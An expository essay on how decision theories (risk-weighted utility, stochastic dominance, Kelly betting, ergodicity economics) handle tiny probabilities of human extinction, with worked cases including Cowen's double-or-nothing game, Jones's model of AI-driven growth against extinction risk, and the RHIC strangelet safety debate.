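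That happens to be the size of E, and it is below Buffon's threshold, though she calls the estimate conservative. A deeper worry, from a commenter on Francis's summary, is that if I have no influence over the other donors, it is unclear why the chance that we all succeed together should matter to my decision, at least if I care only about outcomes. This seems right about individuals, but the problem doesn't arise for a government that could order all 100,000 launches, since it can treat them as one decision.

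### Caution about risk

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, introduces Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility with the example of a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a reserve where she will certainly see 49, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49, but choosing the sure 49 hardly seems irrational.

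Buchak's rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u1, u2 and u3, from worst to best, and probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the value is

u1 + r(p2 + p3) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p^2, the person is cautious. A half chance gets a weight of a quarter, so the gamble on 100 species is worth only 25. This kind of caution can also explain why people switch preferences in Allais's paradox.

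For a danger with probability p, the improvement is avoiding it, which has probability 1 − p. The loss therefore gets a weight of 1 − r(1 − p), which is 2p − p^2 when r(p) = p^2. M's 1% becomes 1.99%, and E's 1 in 100,000 becomes almost 2 in 100,000. If we consider each danger on its own, both programmes nearly double in value, to about 80 million lives for M and 2 × 10^12 for E, so E still wins. As before, E loses if only present deaths count.

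Caution matters much more when the small chance is of something good. Suppose again that a government can save a million people for certain or try to prevent an extinction that would otherwise happen. By expected value, the attempt is better if its chance of success is above 1 in 100 billion. With r(p) = p^2, the chance must be above roughly 1 in 316,000.

But the rule doesn't prevent recklessness. A chance p of a payoff with utility y is worth r(p) × y, so if utility has no upper limit, a large enough y can outweigh any certain payoff, however small r(p) is. The St. Petersburg paradox also comes back if the bank pays 4^n instead of 2^n. According to the encyclopedia, this commits Buchak to ignoring some small probabilities outright, although Beckstead and Thomas say that she raises the idea without endorsing it.

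### When caution favours extinction

In the calculation for E, extinction was the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers what follows if something else could be worse. He describes four futures and two imaginary charities, one working for a long, happy future and the other for a peaceful end to humanity. The values are in years of extremely happy life. The last two columns show how much a donation to each charity would change the probability of each future, in units of 1 in 10 billion.

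| Future | Value | Chance without a donation | Happy-future charity | Peaceful-end charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^13 | nearly all the rest | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^6 | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The important assumption, in the third column of numbers, is that anything that helps humanity last longer also makes a long, miserable future slightly more likely, though by less than it raises the chance of a long, happy one. Expected value still favours the happy-future charity, by about 2 billion years. But Pettigrew shows that if the risk function is r(p) = p^n, with n above 3/2, donating to the charity that works for extinction is the best choice and donating to the happy-future charity is the worst.

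This happens because the two extreme futures are at opposite ends of the ranking. With n at 3/2, a small increase in the chance of the worst outcome gets a weight of 1.5, while the same increase in the chance of the best outcome gets 1.5 × √p, which is only 0.0015 because p is one in a million. Avoiding misery therefore counts a thousand times as much as gaining happiness. This attitude to risk is not extreme. Someone who holds it would rather be sure of 36 new species than have an even chance of 100 or none. Pettigrew's figures give the same ranking with n as low as 1.1, which describes someone only slightly averse to risk, who would choose 47 sure species over the same gamble.

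The conclusion depends just as heavily on how unlikely the long, happy future is. With n at 3/2 and the same changes in probability, the happy-future charity is better than doing nothing if that future already has more than about an 11% chance, and better than the other charity if that future has more than about a 36% chance. Pettigrew admits his numbers are speculative. People who are cautious about risk can still want humanity to survive if they are optimistic about the future.

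Pettigrew also argues that the conclusion may apply to everyone, including people who enjoy taking risks. He imagines the leader of eight roped climbers who must either turn back or attempt a pitch where a fall would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when a choice could harm other people, the more cautious among them should get extra weight. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, so perhaps we should all choose cautiously on their behalf. This is less convincing than the climbing case because, unlike the climbers, the people of the happy future will exist only if we take the risk.

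Pettigrew considers several replies. One is that art, science and knowledge make a happy future better without making a miserable one correspondingly worse. If they add enough value, the ranking reverses. Counting humanity's mere existence as valuable would have a similar effect, but he thinks humans matter in this way because of what they might achieve, and in the miserable future they never achieve it. Another reply is that people in a comfortable future might evolve to be less cautious. He answers that those who would suffer if things went badly should get more say than the lucky ones.

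One could also reject Buchak's theory because it can lead someone to make choices that leave her worse off overall. Suppose the birdwatcher faces a second choice, between another sure 49 species and a gamble that pays 100 exactly when the first gamble pays nothing. If she takes the sure option both times, she sees 98 species, although the two gambles together guarantee 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, she can plan for them together, and under Buchak's rule she should then take both gambles. If she doesn't know, he argues, her loss is no stranger than those expected-utility maximisers can suffer when new evidence arrives between two bets.

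In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that we should maximise expected value in every moral decision, because all but the most cautious people would prefer that we always do so over a long enough series of decisions. This is a good argument for decisions about hospitals or roads, but it seems weaker for extinction, which is too large to average out against the rest of the series.

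Buchak reached a different conclusion from the same theory in a 2019 lecture. She argued that a fixed sum is best spent on preventing extinction, next best on improving the health of people now alive, and least well on improving the odds of a wonderful future. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which caution gave more weight to preventing a disaster and less to a small chance of something good. She and Pettigrew seem to disagree mainly about whether extinction should be ranked as the worst outcome.

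### Better at every level

Tarsney's rule uses no weights or thresholds, because it ranks one option above another only when the first stochastically dominates the second. When M and E are considered on their own, neither dominates the other, so the rule leaves the choice open. Funding M gives a 99.999% chance of avoiding both catastrophes, compared with 99% for funding E, but only funding E rules out extinction.

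*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that this changes if we are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the world contains. For any level of total value, M's catastrophe can bring the total below that level only if the background value is less than 4 billion lives above it. Extinction can do so if the background is up to 10^17 lives above it. Since extinction is 1,000 times less likely, E dominates M if, for every level, the background is more than 1,000 times as likely to be within 10^17 lives above it as within 4 billion.

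For example, suppose the chance that the background lies more than a given distance from its middle value falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every s lives added to that distance. E then dominates M if s is more than roughly 4 trillion lives. This is the same break-even point as for the cap K, because a band much wider than s is hardly more likely to contain the background than one of width s. For someone who counts only present deaths, M dominates once s is above about 600 million. If the background follows a bell curve, E never dominates M, however wide the curve, because the tails fall faster and faster, and far enough out the narrow band contains almost as much probability as the wide one.

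Under these conditions Tarsney's rule agrees with expected value in most ordinary choices but doesn't settle the most extreme gambles. If s is 10 trillion lives, any chance above 1 in 10 million of preventing extinction dominates saving a million people for certain. Below that, the rule permits either choice, whereas expected value requires the gamble down to a chance of 1 in 100 billion. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* notes the oddity that extreme uncertainty about the universe makes the apparent gamble dominate the apparent guarantee.

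Under this rule, two governments with the same facts about M and E could have different obligations because one was less sure how many good lives there are in other galaxies. This is odd, and it counts against the rule. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finds it absurd to say that neither option is more rational whenever neither dominates, and would use the rule only as a backup where expected values fail. A variant of the St. Petersburg game supports Sempere's objection. It pays one unit more than the original for every result except a first heads on the 100th toss, when it pays one unit less. Nearly everyone would rather play the variant, but taken alone, neither game dominates the other.

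### Refusing any chance of catastrophe

All these remedies try to limit the influence of improbable disasters. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky thinks expected utility gives such disasters too little influence. In 1998, she and Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and an offer of 220,000 dollars to swallow one. About half refused. Someone who refuses and is maximizing expected value must value their life at more than 220 trillion dollars, whereas the usual estimates of the value of a life are between 1.7 and 7 million.

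Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, show that ordinary risk aversion can explain a refusal at one in a billion. But some subjects said they would refuse however many pills there were. No expected-utility theory allows that, because as the chance of death approaches zero, the deal approaches a free gift of 220,000 dollars. Chichilnisky therefore requires that a ranking be sensitive to rare events, however small their probability. In the pill example, her formula becomes

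λ × (expected value) + (1 − λ) × (value of the catastrophe),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the second part doesn't depend on the probability at all. For someone who values their life at 3 million dollars, a λ below about 0.93 means refusing the pill at any odds.

Suppose that M's and E's catastrophes are the only dangers, that λ is 0.9, and that only present deaths count. Funding M leaves extinction possible, which counts as 800 million deaths, while funding E leaves mass death possible, which counts as 436 million. E is now better, although M's expected value is 500 times as high. But if humanity could still die out in some other way, the second part of the formula is the same for both programmes and cancels, so M is better again. The formula ranks E higher only if E removes the last possibility of extinction, which no real programme could do.

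The experiment is also weak evidence about how we ought to choose. On Buffon's mortality tables, a 56-year-old had about a one-in-a-billion chance of dying each second. People who would refuse the pill at any odds presumably accept larger risks every day for much smaller rewards. They may have doubted the researchers' odds, or disliked the idea of swallowing something that might be poison.

Maximin is a simpler and more extreme rule, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended using it only when the worst case is catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities. Maximin favours E if E would make extinction impossible, even if extinction had only a 1-in-10^300 chance. If extinction remains possible either way, the two programmes tie, and M's 1% chance of saving 4 billion people makes no difference.

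Buchak's theory approaches maximin as people become more cautious. With r(p) = p^100,000, E beats M even if only present deaths count. But if unending suffering is possible, extinction is no longer the worst outcome. Maximin would then favour any policy that ruled out such suffering, including a painless end to humanity.

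## What happens when humanity's survival is staked again and again?

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, 2022). Bankman-Fried said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing.

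Bankman-Fried had two caveats. A second Earth in our own universe might not double the total value, because people might have settled that planet eventually anyway. It would also be hard to know that the offer was real. He set these aside to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen asked, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He named no point at which he would stop.

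FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). But we can't judge from the company's failure whether Bankman-Fried's reasoning about the game was sound.

### A game with no best place to stop

Each round multiplies the expected value of the world by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. The table counts today's world, including its expected future, as 1.

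| Rounds planned | Value if the world survives them all | Chance that it does | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 6 × 10^-30 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 10^301 | 4 × 10^-293 | 400 million |

A plan to play 100 rounds has about seven times the expected value of leaving the world alone. Yet if a billion worlds had each played 100 rounds every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one attempt had succeeded would be only about 1 in 400.

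Adding one more round to any finite number of rounds raises the expected value by 2%, so no plan is best. You could commit to exactly 100 rounds, but if the world survived them, you would face the same odds as at the start, and expected value would again favour playing. Someone who maximises expected value at every step therefore never stops. The chance of surviving n rounds is 0.51^n, which approaches zero as n grows, so playing forever leaves nothing with probability 1. Its expected value is zero, which is worse than not playing, even though the expected value of finite plans grows without limit as they get longer. As with the devil's trades, a series of steps that each look like an improvement ends in disaster.

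Cowen's game resembles the St. Petersburg game in that each further success doubles the prize and roughly halves the chance of getting that far. But a St. Petersburg player gets paid when the run ends, so someone who tosses three tails and then heads wins 16 dollars. In Cowen's game, the result that ends the run destroys everything, and the only way to keep the winnings is to stop first. A single St. Petersburg ticket also has infinite expected value, while any plan to play a finite number of rounds of Cowen's game has a finite expected value.

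Cowen's game becomes a true St. Petersburg game if a random device has a 1% chance of ending it after each win. The chance of continuing after a win is then 99%, but 0.99 × 1.02 is still more than 1, so each round adds more to the expected value than the last. The total is therefore infinite, even though everything would still disappear about 99% of the time.

### Betting only part of what you have

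Gamblers usually protect themselves by staking a fraction of their money. The best-known rule for choosing the fraction comes from a 1956 paper by John L. Kelly, whom *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes as an associate of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. If a gambler stakes a fraction f of their wealth on a bet that doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it, their wealth is multiplied by 1 + f or by 1 − f. Over many rounds it grows at a rate per round close to

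p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. At Cowen's odds that means staking 2%. Wealth then grows by about 0.02% a round, so it takes roughly 3,500 rounds to double. A gambler who stakes more than about 4% will typically get poorer in the long run, although every bet is in their favour.

*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains why Kelly wanted such a rule. Maximising expected wealth means staking everything every time, which brings ruin at the first loss. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is 7.2 times the starting sum for a gambler who stakes everything and 1.04 times for one who stakes 2%. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* points out that a few extremely lucrative outcomes raise the aggressive strategy's mean.

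The Kelly rule isn't especially safe either. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends the rule but reports a simulation that shows its risks. Gamblers who followed it started with 1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% on the stake. In 1,000 trials, the median gambler finished with about 17,000 and 166 finished with more than 100,000, but 130 failed to finish ahead and one was left with 18. When gamblers staked half as much, 46 failed to finish ahead and only one finished with more than 100,000.

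If money comes in whole units, Ziemba says, a Kelly gambler presumably rounds the stake down and stops betting when one unit is left. Humanity has one Earth, so it can stake all or nothing, and staking all of it puts ln(0), which is minus infinity, into the formula. A Kelly gambler therefore refuses Cowen's bet. But they would also have to refuse a 99.9999% chance of making the world a trillion times better, for the same reason. Nor can they rank two policies that each leave some chance of extinction, presumably including Programmes M and E, because both score minus infinity. At Cowen's odds, the rule would become useful if humanity had 50 separate Earths and could stake one.

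### Should averages over time replace expected value?

The physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues think the mistake is using expected values at all, and they call their alternative ergodicity economics. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over many copies of it at one moment equals the average of one copy over a long time. Wealth that grows or shrinks by percentages is not ergodic.

Suppose many people each stake half of their wealth at Cowen's odds, again and again. Their average wealth is expected to rise by 1% a round. But each person's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 in about 51 rounds out of 100 and by 0.5 in the other 49, an overall loss of about 12% a round. After 100 rounds, the expected average is 2.7 times the starting wealth, while a typical person has about two millionths of what they began with. Peters argues that we should go by the growth rate over time, since each of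 us lives through only one history.

*The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) applies this to the St. Petersburg game. Judged by its effect on the growth rate of wealth, a ticket is worth at most about $11 to someone who has $1,000. A player with logarithmic utility would pay the same, because when wealth multiplies, its long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of the growth factor. Peters's logarithm arises because gains and losses compound. He insists that it is not a utility and has nothing to do with how much anyone enjoys money.

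He also answers Menger, who showed that large enough prizes make even logarithmic utility infinite. According to *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), which he wrote with Murray Gell-Mann, Menger neglected a second infinity, on the side of losses. A ticket so expensive that it could leave the player with nothing has an infinitely bad effect on growth. This caps the price, but the player would still pay any amount that could not ruin them.

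Some experimental evidence supports the theory as a description of how people choose. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and a roughly linear one when gambles added or subtracted fixed amounts. People who maximise growth over time would be expected to choose this way, but the result is weaker evidence about how anyone ought to choose, and weaker still when everyone's life is at stake.

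The theory has the same problem with Cowen's game as the Kelly rule does. Any bet with some chance of total loss has a long-run growth rate of minus infinity, whatever the odds.

### Samuelson's reply

Paul Samuelson had been arguing against the Kelly rule for decades before Peters took up the question. In 1979 he opened *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* by conceding that someone who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth will end up ahead of him with a probability that approaches certainty as the number of bets grows. He denied that this gave him a reason to bet the same way.

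The 100-round game illustrates his point. The gambler who stakes everything finishes behind the Kelly gambler except in 6 cases out of 10^30, but in those cases finishes about 1.75 × 10^29 times richer. Knowing who will almost certainly finish ahead doesn't tell us by how much, and whether the rare fortune makes up for the usual ruin depends on the fortune's utility. The Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for someone whose utility is logarithmic, as Ziemba agrees.

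In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson warned that a long series of good bets, though almost certain to make a profit, still carries a small chance of a very large loss. Ross (1999) replied that accepting such a series is quite common and consistent with expected utility. They were discussing bets where repetition makes a loss less likely, whereas repetition in Cowen's game makes ruin almost certain.

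Samuelson also objected that the growth rate matters only to someone who can play forever. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) replies that an expected value "assumes an infinite number of parallel universes". This is a fair criticism of anyone who defends expected value by appealing to repeated gambles, but it doesn't apply to the von Neumann–Morgenstern argument, which starts from preferences among single gambles.

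Some economists have been harsher. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023), by a specialist in mathematical economics, criticises Peters for never defining the problem he is trying to solve. It interprets his advice as maximising the geometric growth rate, which Peters acknowledges is Kelly's rule. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), from Peters's side, argues that people who maximise expected utility also do best in the long run if and only if their utility function matches the way their wealth grows. So the two sides largely agree about which choices maximise growth, but disagree about whether growth is what we should want. Someone who cares about the total number of happy lives has no obvious reason to care about its growth rate instead.

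In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2025) make Paul Samuelson's criticism precise. They show that over a long enough period, expected utility usually depends on one or two unusual frequencies of good and bad luck. Which ones matter depends on how rare each is and how much utility is at stake if it happens. In the crowd that stakes half its wealth for 100 rounds, about half of the expected wealth comes from people who win at least 76 times, and the chance of doing so is about 1 in 4 million. For someone sufficiently averse to risk, unusually bad runs matter most instead. Weitzman needed a heavy tail to make rare disasters decisive, but here ordinary luck is enough because it compounds. The result also applies to populations, for which ruin means extinction. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should choose this way.

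### One bet or many?

Someone who finds Cowen's game absurd may object to accepting the bet every time it is offered, or to accepting it even once. These objections need different arguments.

A limit on value is enough to rule out playing forever, but the best plan may still continue long past the point where the world has almost certainly been destroyed. In the earlier formula, K(1 − e^(−x/K)), let x now be the good in the world, measured in multiples of today's. Another round then has a higher expected value than stopping only while x is below about 4% of K. If K is 1,000, the best plan is six rounds, which leaves a 1-in-57 chance that anything survives. If K is a million, the best plan is 16 rounds, which leaves a 1-in-48,000 chance. Eden and colleagues similarly note that people with some bounded utilities still respond to extremely rare runs of luck.

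These grounds justify rejecting even the first round only if K is below about 25. A person-affecting view also gives a reason to reject it, because the people of the second Earth don't exist yet, so the bet exposes everyone alive to a 49% chance of death and offers them nothing in return. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^2, the gamble is worth 0.51^2 × 2, or about 0.52, just over half the value of what the world already has. Ignoring small probabilities makes no difference to a single round, since neither probability is small.

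Even someone who accepts expected value without limit should turn down nearly every real offer of this kind. The expected gain is so small that a 4% chance that winning would fail to double the value would cancel it, and Bankman-Fried's own caveats are reason enough for that much doubt. In the pure hypothetical, though, someone who plays the first round because two Earths are always twice as good as one has the same reason to play the next. They could pick a number of rounds in advance and stick to it, but they couldn't use expected value to choose the number.

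### Faster growth at the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones has analysed a less fanciful gamble, in which artificial intelligence might make everyone much richer or kill everyone. He published the model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), but the figures below are from his 2023 working paper of the same name.

In the simplest version, using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society decides how long to keep using it. Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. People in the United States today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. Because AI's growth rate is ten times its risk, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

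If utility were proportional to consumption, that ratio would always be 1, so society would never stop and extinction would be certain, as in Cowen's game. With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises slowly as people get richer. Society should then go on for 40 years, which would make everyone 55 times richer but carry a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than this, which puts an upper limit on utility. If a standard measure of risk aversion is 2, rather than the 1 of logarithmic utility, society should stop after 4.5 years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. But if the annual risk is 2%, it shouldn't start in either case. Jones says that both risk figures are made up, so the advice to go on for 40 years rests on a guess.

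In the second version, the risk comes all at once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
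| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because utility has an upper limit no matter how much people consume.

Logarithmic utility leads society to take large risks here, though it made the Kelly gambler refuse every all-or-nothing bet. The results differ because Jones takes the logarithm of the survivors' consumption and gives death a utility of zero rather than minus infinity. On his scale, life today has a utility of 6, and doubling everyone's consumption raises it to about 6.7. That would justify a one-time risk of about 10%, far below Cowen's 49%.

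The limit on utility also applies only to consumption. Jones's society values extra years of life in full, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when risk aversion is 2. In another of his examples, doubling people's lifespans doubles the population. If future people count as much as present ones, society should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. This society would therefore take Cowen's bet, which has a 49% chance of losing everything and otherwise doubles the number of people, even though its utility from consumption is bounded.

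Giving future generations more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, and utility is bounded, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as later generations count for more, because ordinary growth would eventually bring them close to the limit on utility anyway. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's calculations, because so many future people would benefit from longer lives.

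Jones leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The society he models also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

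## How have real decisions weighed extinction against smaller losses?

People have seldom had to say openly how small a chance of extinction is small enough. One occasion came in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. A letter in *Scientific American* asked whether it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another possible disaster, involving "strangelets", which he also thought "not plausible". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his attempt at reassurance seems to have started the controversy.

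A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract the positive nuclei around it, absorb them and grow. In the worst case, it would turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. They finished by the end of September 1999 and found no reason for delay, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Their main argument was theoretical. In the revised version of their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues list four things that would all have to be true for a disaster to happen: strange matter is stable in bulk, very small lumps of it last long enough to matter, the collider can make such lumps, and the lumps are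 negatively charged. They give reasons to doubt each one. They also point out that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a gap in the argument from the Moon. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, any strangelet it makes flies off at nearly the speed of light and probably breaks up in its next collision. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and make the stars explode. Since only a few stars per galaxy explode every thousand years, the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet must be below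 10^-19. RHIC would produce 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 × 10^-9 a year, or 2 × 10^-8 over its planned ten years.

### From a bound to a death toll

Dar and colleagues called their result "a safe and stringent upper bound". Kent asked how many deaths that bound would imply. The table uses his population figure of 6 billion and, in the last column, his estimate of 10^17 future lives.

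| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Expected present deaths at the bound | Expected loss including future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10^-11 | 0.12 | 2 million |
| Exploding stars, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^-8 | 120 | 2 billion |
| Exploding stars, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10^-6 | 12,000 | 200 billion |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10^-5 | 60,000 | 1 trillion |

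The last bound equals the risk that Programme E removes, so someone who would fund E could not dismiss a danger of that size.

Kent found that the physicists had misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but if the true risk were 2 × 10^-9 a year, a run that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven report claimed "a comfortable margin of error" even for bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000. In a 2015 note, Kent guessed how this happened. The Moon's survival rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC, because the Moon would then have had practically no chance of lasting this long. But on the most cautious assumptions in that first version, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000.

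After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and his three colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions. In the revised version, they say they "do not attempt to decide" what risk is acceptable and rely on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one, because Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in 2003.

To find an acceptable limit, he turned to British rules on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed group until it was below 1 in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. With five deaths per accident, the calculation is:

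1. A 1-in-a-million chance of killing 5 people is 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year.
2. Dividing by 6 × 10^9 people gives a yearly chance of killing everyone of about 8 × 10^-16, which Kent rounds to 10^-15.
3. Counting 10^17 future lives makes the loss about 10^7 times larger, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

The main bound from exploding stars is 2 million times higher than the first limit and 20 trillion times higher than the second. Kent regards the first as a lenient standard because it gives no weight to future people or to risk aversion.

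The radiation rules may not reveal what society thinks a life is worth. Regulators may set a strict limit because operators can meet it cheaply, and governments accept far more expected deaths on the roads. A limit derived from road policy would be much looser than 10^-15, although counting future lives would still lower it by a factor of 10^7.

### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on RHIC's expected toll, not an estimate of it. The bound is the largest risk that the evidence allows, and the evidence is equally consistent with a risk of zero, which is what current theory implies. Kent asks whether the bound would be reassuring by itself. To judge that, he argues, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound.

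One can't just multiply the bound by the small chance that the theory is wrong, because the bounds depend on theory too. Suppose strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but then decay. Those made in space would decay before they reached a star, while one made at RHIC might survive long enough to start the disaster, so the bound from exploding stars would no longer apply. Kent's earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, lists further loopholes. Jaffe and colleagues accept that such loopholes exist, but reply that a loophole in the bound does not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. That seems right, and it is why the case for safety had to rest mainly on the theoretical arguments.

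Álvaro de Rújula, who led the corresponding panel at CERN, told *New Scientist* that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". He was right if he meant that the product is not a forecast, but the multiplication is a fair test of whether the bound alone is good enough. Kent thinks that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever its scientific benefits, and infers that a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing everyone is at least as unacceptable.

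Kent concedes more to those who want to weigh benefits against his limit of 10^-15. He grants that new physics might one day lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and that the chance of this, though small, may not be small compared with 10^-15. He adds that unforeseen discoveries could also do harm.

Kent has less sympathy for the view that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural ones. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and if one in ten of these impacts would wipe us out, the risk of extinction from them is about 10^-9 a year. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed this "asteroid test". Kent replies that everyone now alive will die of something, but an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that this hardly changes the total. The test wouldn't have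 helped much, since the main bound of 2 × 10^-9 a year is twice the asteroid figure.

### Does fairness make shared deaths less bad?

Kent's inference from 120 certain deaths depended on the assumption that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that a preference for sharing risks equally implies that killing N people is less than N times as bad.

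Suppose that one of two policies will kill Ann and leave Bob safe, while the other gives each of them a separate 50% chance of death. Both policies have one expected death. Many people would think the second fairer, but it has a 1/4 chance of killing both, a 1/2 chance of killing one and a 1/4 chance of killing nobody. If C(1) and C(2) are the costs of one and two deaths, someone who prefers the second policy must hold that

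1/4 × C(2) + 1/2 × C(1) < C(1), and therefore C(2) < 2 × C(1).

Treating two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one matters when billions of lives are at stake, even if the discount is mild. If the harm of N deaths is N^0.9, a 2 × 10^-8 chance of killing 6 billion people is as bad as about 17 certain deaths, instead of the 120 that result from counting every death equally.

But the example doesn't show that fairness requires accepting a chance that both people die. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that Keeney's result depends on the risks being independent. If a single coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob dies, each has a 50% chance of dying, which is just as fair as the separate risks, but exactly one of them dies. Someone can therefore care about fairness and still think that two deaths are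 at least twice as bad as one, provided they count fairness separately from the death toll.

In the collider case, everyone already bears the same risk, because everyone would die together. Fairness could favour running that risk over 120 certain deaths only if those deaths would fall on particular people, such as the laboratory's neighbours, and not if the 120 were chosen by lottery from the whole world.

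The survey evidence supports Kent. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) reports that most respondents preferred the certain loss of one unidentified person in a population of N to giving each of the N people an independent 1/N chance of death. This doesn't settle how bad large disasters are, but it suggests that most people aren't concerned with equal risk when they think about them. In any case, Kent's inference doesn't require an aversion to catastrophe. If every death counts the same, the two options are equally bad.

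### Compton's three in a million

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, had decided not to go ahead if the chance of this was shown to exceed three in a million. He reportedly added that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

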